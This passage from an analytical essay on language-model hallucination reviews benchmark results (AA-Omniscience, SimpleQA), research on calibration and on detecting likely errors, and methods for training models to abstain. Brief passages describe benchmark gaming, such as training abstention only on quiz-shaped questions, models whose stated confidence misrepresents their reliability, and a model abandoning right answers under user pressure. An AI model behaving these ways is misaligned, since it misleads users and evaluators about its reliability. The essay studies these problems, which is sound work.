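That calculation slightly overstates the benefit of abstaining, because some guesses are right and a model that stops guessing loses them. The hallucination rate can also mislead in comparisons over time, because it can rise even when the number of false answers doesn't. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because 10 of the 50 responses that were not correct were wrong answers. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it used to skip, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but they are now 10 of only 25 responses that were not correct, so the rate doubles to 40%.

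### Similar net scores, different numbers of errors

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing the 600 it had published with the first version and those that no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and repaired faulty ones. These changes alone lower most models' scores, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

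By the end of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). These figures imply that it answered between 58% and 59% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is about 4.6% of all questions. On the remaining 37% or so, it abstained or answered only partially.

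Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same series, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. (A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on the net score, not the hallucination rate.) Only an upper limit can be worked out for Argon's accuracy on this version. The third-best net score was 46 and Argon was not among the top three, so with a hallucination rate of 4% its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Argon therefore answered between 2% and 4% of all questions wrong, probably fewer than Carbon, but it also gave far fewer right answers.

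Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68% at its maximum reasoning setting, but it answered 22% of questions incorrectly, which reduced its net score to 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 at its maximum setting and an accuracy of 66% at the setting just below. If its accuracy was about the same at the maximum, it answered about 18% of questions incorrectly, roughly four times as many as Carbon, although its net score was only six points lower than Carbon's.

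Per hundred questions, Fable gives nine or ten more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If the extra answers were guesses that Carbon would have withheld, about a third of them were right. This is only a rough reading of the totals, because the two models may know different things, but it shows why the net score favours Carbon. An answer with a one-in-three chance of being right is not worth giving when the threshold is 50%.

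Two models from the first version also have almost identical net scores but very different error rates. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon has a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra has 43. Argon was right on 50% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 15% on the rest, so it was wrong on 7.5% of all questions. Astra was right on 63% and had a hallucination rate of 51% on the rest, so it was wrong on about 19%. Someone who switched from Argon to Astra would get 13 more right answers per hundred questions and about 11 more wrong ones.

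Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. At the test's penalty of one point, the two models are almost level. With a penalty of three points, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues suggest as a possible change, Astra would lead about 54 to 46.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's models are useful to compare because their knowledge and their tendency to guess changed at different times. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same hallucination rate, but its accuracy was no higher than 39%. The newer model answered many more questions correctly, but was just as likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. Wrong answers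 still fell from at least 54% of all questions to about 41%, entirely because of the model's greater knowledge.

The next step went the other way. An early 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%, slightly above the launch figure, and that of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55%. The hallucination rate, meanwhile, fell by 38 points, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, which brought it to about 50%. Argon, in September 2026, had a much lower rate again, but its accuracy was five points below that of 3.1 Pro. On the first version of the test, the three models compare as follows:

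| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Partial answer or abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42.5% |

Wrong answers fell by about four fifths between the first model and the last, while accuracy fell by six points. Greater knowledge can't explain the drop in wrong answers, because the models didn't gain any by this measure. I think this is the best evidence for the first premise. A model with similar knowledge could have avoided stating a falsehood on most of the questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong.

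The later reduction in wrong answers came with a greater loss of right ones. Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, about 16 wrong answers disappeared for one right answer lost, although that ratio is very approximate because the figures are rounded. Between 3.1 Pro and Argon, 15 wrong answers disappeared for five right ones lost. Argon may be withholding answers that 3.1 Pro would have given. If so, about a quarter of the withheld answers would have been right, and withholding them was the correct choice under the test's scoring. Alternatively, Argon may have less factual knowledge. The published totals fit either explanation, and only a comparison of the two models' answers to the same questions could distinguish them.

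In August, between the releases of 3.1 Pro and Argon, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers. The firm changed the graders of two other tests at the same time and found that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. A change of that size couldn't explain a fall from 50% to 15%, though it might affect a comparison where accuracy differs by only one or two points.

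Carbon has published scores only for version 1.1, so its place in the series depends on that version. On those questions its accuracy is roughly ten points or more above Argon's, and 4.6% of its answers are wrong, against 2% to 4% for Argon. Google thus raised accuracy a good deal while adding at most a few wrong answers per hundred questions, so in this case a low error rate did not require a less knowledgeable model.

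Other companies did not do the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the first version, so it was wrong on about 37% of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two points less accurate but was wrong on 22.5%, which shows that models with almost the same factual accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* (roughly, "the most expensive model in the world also hallucinates the most") concluded from GPT-5.5's result that frontier models were not improving, only becoming more confident when wrong. That conclusion was premature, because five months later Astra was both more accurate and wrong about half as often.

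### What size and general capability predict

In the results, larger or more capable models are more accurate, but they don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Greater capability therefore can't be relied on to reduce the errors that come from guessing.

Jackson and colleagues compared models whose developers publish their size in parameters, the values set during training. Larger models were clearly more accurate. This fits the account of arbitrary facts, which a model has to store one by one. Artificial Analysis considers the link strong enough to infer a model's size from its accuracy. In *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), the firm suggested that the model's large lead in accuracy might mean it was much bigger than its competitors.

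In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, beat some models of its own size and some larger ones. The paper concludes that reducing hallucination depends on something besides scale, and that changes in architecture or training might reduce it.

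The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index measures general capability by averaging a range of tests. A model's score on the index did not reliably predict either strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed so often that their net scores were poor. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had fallen behind on general tasks but still had one of the better net scores.

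Capability and guessing rose together in a later release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 61 on the index in mid-2026, five points above Opus 4.8, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when uncertain. Its result on AA-Omniscience still improved by seven points. If that is the net score, and if Opus 4.8 answered about half the questions correctly, accuracy must have risen by about nine points, which outweighed a rise of about two points in wrong answers.

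In the version 1.1 results, the most accurate models also differ from those with the lowest hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, at various settings, had the three highest accuracies, while Argon, Carbon and Cohere's Command A+ had the three lowest hallucination rates. Carbon also had the highest score on the general index, 59, ten points ahead of Fable 5.1, the most accurate model.

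The current index can't serve as an independent check because it includes AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up another 5%. A model that lowers its hallucination rate by 40 points and changes nothing else therefore gains two points on the index, which is more than Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5.

The index now penalises confident errors, as OpenAI had urged for the main benchmarks, but only mildly. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra answer improves the combined score from the two components only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right.

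### What a low hallucination rate can hide

A program that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score is also zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. They acknowledged this limitation but said it rarely mattered in practice. The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them, and the next-lowest attempted 65%.

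The objection is stronger against the hallucination rate than against the net score. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. Accuracy closely follows size, so the model probably declined most of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a less extreme case. At launch it was wrong on about 22% of questions, fewer than Claude 4.1 Opus, but right on only 16%. Jackson and colleagues thought such models might suit systems that can pass an unanswered question to a search tool. Haiku would be a poor source of facts for someone without such a tool.

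Carbon answers more than half of a deliberately difficult set of questions correctly and scores 54 points more than a program that always abstained would. Abstaining therefore doesn't explain the leading results of late 2026. Anyone quoting a hallucination rate should still give the accuracy beside it.

Another objection is that people rarely use chatbots the way AA-Omniscience tests them. Every question in it has one short answer, and the instructions include an invitation to abstain. Most users don't include one, and they often want several paragraphs, in which a model can be right about one thing and wrong about the next. A Google spokesperson similarly told the New York Times that SimpleQA did not reflect what people search for, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

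The format could make models look worse or better than they are in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues expected only experts to know the answers, so Carbon's 4.6% does not estimate how often it is wrong about everyday matters. However, longer exchanges seem to produce more errors. The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* that Claude Opus 4.5 without web search gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases on HalluHard, a test that uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The evidence for the first premise is therefore strongest for single facts, where a model can simply decline to answer instead of guessing.

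Even there, not every wrong answer is a guess. A model may have good reason to be confident in a false statement it learned from its training text, and a rule against guessing would not stop it from repeating that statement. The grading is also sometimes strict. Under its instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software. Many of Carbon's remaining errors may be of these kinds, in which case abstaining more often would help Carbon less than it helped Gemini 3 Pro.

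Developers may also tune their models to the test. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions so that companies could use them to make models more reliable. It kept the rest private because a model trained on those could score well without being any more reliable. For version 1.1, it compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. But the comparison dates from the launch, when few if any of the models could have trained on the newly published questions. It shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole set, but it can't rule out that developers will train on them later.

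A developer also would not need to see any of the questions. It could train a model to abstain whenever a question is short and obscure and the instructions permit "I don't know". The model would then give fewer wrong answers to questions of that form, but the improvement might not carry over to a long report or a programming task. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon, Carbon's successor, had the company's lowest rate of fabrication yet in Antigravity, its software for programming agents. Programming is very different from answering a quiz, so the result would suggest a broader change in behaviour, but it comes from Google's internal testing.

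## Whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong

The second premise of the engineering claim is that models carry a usable signal of when they are wrong. Researchers have found one in many models since 2022. It is less certain how well this signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The worse it does so, the more right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

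Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 errors. A cutoff of 50% keeps all the errors, and a cutoff of 70% rejects every answer, including the correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

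The second model is 90% confident in 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It is 30% confident in the other 50, and 15 of those are right, so it is also perfectly calibrated. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it avoids 35 of its 40 errors but loses 15 of its 60 right answers, which leaves 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The first model scores 0.5 and the second about 0.81.

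Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination. A model that is 99% confident when right and 98% confident when wrong is badly calibrated, but a developer could remove all its errors by withholding every answer below 99%. No cutoff can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in all of them.

### Four ways to read a model's uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter. In free text, the model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and other phrasings, so a low probability may reflect only uncertainty about wording. Companies do not always let outsiders see these probabilities.

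Users can ask a chatbot how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text and can be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives two examples. A model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know the answer when asked whether it did. On another question, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

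A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This takes more computation but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Researchers who can read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Training a probe requires example answers labelled right or wrong, and the probe may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

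### Measuring disagreement by meaning

The best-known method based on repeated answers is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random numbers used to generate the text. When asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

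The method has three steps. It first samples ten answers to the same question. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes that judgement. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each group, and the sum runs over all groups. The standard version calculates *p* from the token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of sampled answers in each group.

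Suppose that ten answers about sotorasib, all worded differently, fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| KRAS G12V | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The entropy is about 1.03. If all ten answers had meant G12C, it would have been zero. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or about 2.30, in both cases, so the result would not show whether the model was confident or guessing.

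Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, life sciences, mathematics and general knowledge. The method had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

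They also applied the method to GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. A program split each biography into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim answered, and checked whether GPT-4 gave the same answers when asked them. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can go wrong. A model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one answer and as 1 October 1998 in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a probable error.

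### What early models could predict about themselves

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, was the first broad test of whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. It used pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the options appeared as lettered choices. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models tended not to choose it. This suggests that models may also have difficulty abstaining, which likewise requires them to reject every specific answer.

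In another experiment, the researchers added an output to the network and trained it to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, before the model had proposed any answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to find out how often the model was right. On new trivia questions, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing stories. Training on all four kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.881 for Python functions and 0.853 for stories. It also raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 on mathematical word problems, which neither version of the predictor had been trained on.

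A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar capability that were pretrained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions seem to reflect something about the particular model, though they may largely reflect how hard the questions are in general.

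Anthropic researchers briefly tested the effects of post-training and found the same kind of damage to calibration that OpenAI later reported for GPT-4. Anthropic's models appeared badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. A single adjustment that spread the probabilities more evenly largely fixed this on three different tests, so in this case post-training had distorted the models' confidence levels more than it had destroyed the information in them. The researchers cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do harm that no such adjustment could undo.

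Calibration also improved between generations of OpenAI's models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

### Stated confidence in current models

Recent studies mostly rely on models' stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions required calculation or reasoning about physical objects. Others asked for a specific word from a well-known book, or for a fact unavailable to the models, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

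The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence. A score above 0.1875 does not by itself prove poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. A model that was always 60% confident, and right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24. An equally accurate and perfectly calibrated model that split its answers evenly between 90% and 30% confidence would score 0.15. Flash-Lite's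 score does prove poor calibration, because it is above 0.25, the worst score expected of a perfectly calibrated model.

For the same reason, larger models may have had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation just because they got more questions right, even if they were no better at judging their own answers.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models with a quiz about charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 98%, but it was right only 84% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also averaged 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 89% confidence and was also right 97% of the time. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's 14-point gap contrasts with its strong result on ConfidenceBench.

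In the same study, models searched a folder of synthetic financial documents for answers that depended on several linked facts. Sánchez concludes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, which is a failure of discrimination. He acknowledges that some of the study's conclusions depend on the program that graded the answers.

A model can also state a useful level of confidence and then fail to act on it. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, while Llama 4 Scout did the opposite. Sonnet nevertheless changed its answers very easily when a user contradicted it.

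The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes mixed results on calibration, and cites work in which open and closed frontier models largely failed to put their internal uncertainty into words. They did better when told that they were good at judging their own knowledge, and when trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate self-assessment. Part of the problem is therefore how models report their uncertainty, which developers can improve through training.

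### Signals inside the network

If a model contains information that it doesn't use when it answers, developers could reduce some of its errors without teaching it new facts. In 2025, Anthropic described one possible mechanism, in which features that mark a name as familiar suppress the model's default refusal to answer. The model might then answer a question about a familiar person even though it lacks the fact requested.

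Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer. Their three sets of questions included unanswerable ones, such as open questions that nobody can settle, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

Before writing its first token, a model assigns a score to every possible token. The researchers took the highest score for a token that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score for one that could begin an abstention, such as "Don't know". In about 98% of cases, the model answered if the difference was positive and abstained if it was negative.

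The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models contained information that these questions were unanswerable, but that information had too little effect on the decision.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find which components determined whether the model answered or abstained. They trained the gates to make the model answer or abstain when it should, while applying pressure first to open every gate and then to close it. The components that mattered, a median of 5% of the network, were those whose gates resisted the pressure. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

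Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times cut false answers on unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to about 42%. The models became more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A small classifier that read the components separately made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 points more often than the models themselves, and reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also beat the models' own decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, and on two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the premise, because the extra information came from inside the same networks.

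However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the central case of factual error. Noticing that a passage does not give someone's birthday is different from noticing that a remembered birthday is unreliable.

The two tasks also favour different methods. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of about 0.53 across the ten models in this study, barely above chance. A likely reason is that semantic entropy detects answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, but a model can respond to an unanswerable question in the same way every time, whether by abstaining or by making the same unwarranted assumption.

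### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues accept that models have some signal of when they are likely to be wrong, but doubt that it can ever separate right answers from wrong ones cleanly. They argue that factual accuracy has improved mostly because models have stored more facts, not because they have become better at recognising what they don't know.

Their main evidence is a review of published AUROC values for factual questions, which mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers, or about 39 of the 75 it gives per hundred questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to discard about 28%. The share of right answers discarded falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95, which is higher than they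 found for any method on questions that depend on knowledge.

Yona and colleagues also point out that probes for truthfulness often fail on new kinds of question, and that models sometimes give wrong answers with high internal confidence. Training that taught models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not teach them to report hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. That would explain the training result, but so would a training method poorly suited to factual mistakes.

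Google's recent models seem to have lost fewer right answers than the simulation predicts. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell about as much as in the simulation, but right answers fell by only about 11%. If the two models stored the same facts, Argon must be much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones than the published AUROC range suggests. Argon may instead have stored more facts and withheld more right answers than the totals show. In either case, AUROC values from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the Llama 2 models are weak evidence of what developers can achieve in late 2026.

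Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that better probes might ease the trade-off, though they doubt that a single internal marker of truth covers every obscure fact. They propose that models express their uncertainty instead of choosing only between answering and abstaining. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If the model instead gives all 100 with a warning not to rely on any one of them, the user still gets the 60 right answers.

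They call it faithful uncertainty when a model sounds sure of answers it would repeat if asked again and unsure of answers it would probably contradict. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's words only have to match its internal state, not the facts. It would also help a model decide when to search for information.

The proposal reduces hallucinations, defined as falsehoods presented as fact, but leaves factual accuracy unchanged, so users still have to check hedged answers. Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by saying that a model can limit its warning to a doubtful date or line of code. This would keep warnings short, but it depends on the same imperfect signal of when the model is likely to be wrong.

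### Errors that come with confidence

Suppose that the training text repeatedly gives the same wrong date for a battle and never the right one. The model will probably assign the wrong date a high probability and give it every time, so semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not suited to errors of this kind. A probe could detect them only if something else in the network indicated that the date was doubtful. Yona and colleagues describe them as "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can remove, so the premise that models can tell when they are likely to be wrong fails here.

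Familiar misconceptions may be less of a problem, since people often write to correct them. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could be well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when they could see the answer options. Farquhar and colleagues also argued that a large share of errors were arbitrary, because semantic entropy, which targets arbitrary errors, outperformed probes that can also detect other kinds. That was true of the models they tested, but the share of arbitrary errors should shrink as developers train models to stop guessing.

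Models also have difficulty telling when they are likely to be wrong about niche subjects they half know. Yona and colleagues cite AUROC values of only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies, which involve many obscure facts. Models may be worst at recognizing their errors on the subjects where people most need them to.

Sometimes a model can recall the facts it needs but combines them wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models had to choose between the two names without using the web. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the facts it needed.

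Hu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to associations that are common in the training text and override the decisive detail. Their mathematical account assumes that the model is at least as confident in the answer from the misleading association as it would be in the right one. If that assumption is correct, the model's probabilities would give little warning of these mistakes.

The same problem appeared in a set of 500 questions about everyday choices, where the tempting option broke some practical constraint in the question. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of them, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. To avoid these mistakes, a model would have to become more capable of reasoning about the information in the question. A better sense of which facts it has stored would not prevent them.

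## Training models to abstain instead of guessing

A model may have a signal that its answer is probably wrong and still give that answer. The third premise of the engineering claim is that training can make models abstain in response to such signals without losing too many right answers. Most of the tests developers use to compare models favor guessing over abstaining.

### Why guessing wins

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy for any question with a finite number of possible answers, however unsure the model is. One of the answers must be right, so at least one has a probability above zero,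 and giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining.

They also examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench (in which models repair real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level academic questions). Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even there, guessing may score higher than abstaining, because the grading instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations.

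A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, and let *L* be the number of points that a wrong answer loses. On average, answering earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

points, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore better when *p* × (1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, which means

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive as the 3-point penalty by giving one point for a right answer, 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* points on average, which beats abstaining only if *p* is above 75%.

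No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose open-rubric questions, which include the scoring rule. A model could then guess where errors are harmless and abstain where they are harmful, as students adjust to an exam's marking scheme.

### Four models under hidden and stated rules

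Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rules would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. (The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) In the method they chose, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

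When the models saw only the question and no scoring rule, the published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised every model's average score per question, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28. But accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer's model would rank lower with the check on any leaderboard that counts only right answers.

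Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. This time, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the gain was only one or two points, partly because of how the test was designed. Abstaining can't improve a score when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Stating the rule makes that switch possible, but the result doesn't show that abstaining no longer reduced accuracy.

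Stating the rule in the prompt also raised scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, though Gemini's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. Some of the guessing was therefore default behavior that an added sentence could change.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always abstains. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right. If the model had answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right, more than three quarters should have been right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the models might instead have estimated their chances well and failed to apply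 the rule.

The researchers also reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, it was right on 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini, and wrong on 76.7%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right, so most of the guesses it had withheld would have been wrong.

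The losses from caution can be much larger than that. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) used prompts alone to make eleven models more careful on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each model listed the information it needed, gave its confidence in each item, and answered only if its average confidence was at least 90%. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%. The models lost about two right answers for every error they avoided, so the procedure is worthwhile only if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

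### From examples to rewards

Developers can also train a model to abstain. One approach, R-Tuning, uses written examples. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built such examples by asking a model each training question 256 times. If none of the responses was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", and they then fine-tuned the model on the result. Because the labels depend on what that model gets right, the method partly addresses Schulman's objection that people who write training answers don't know what the model has stored.

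TruthRL trains a model with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and each response scores 1 point if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. An algorithm called GRPO compares each response's score with the average for that question and makes those that scored above average more likely.

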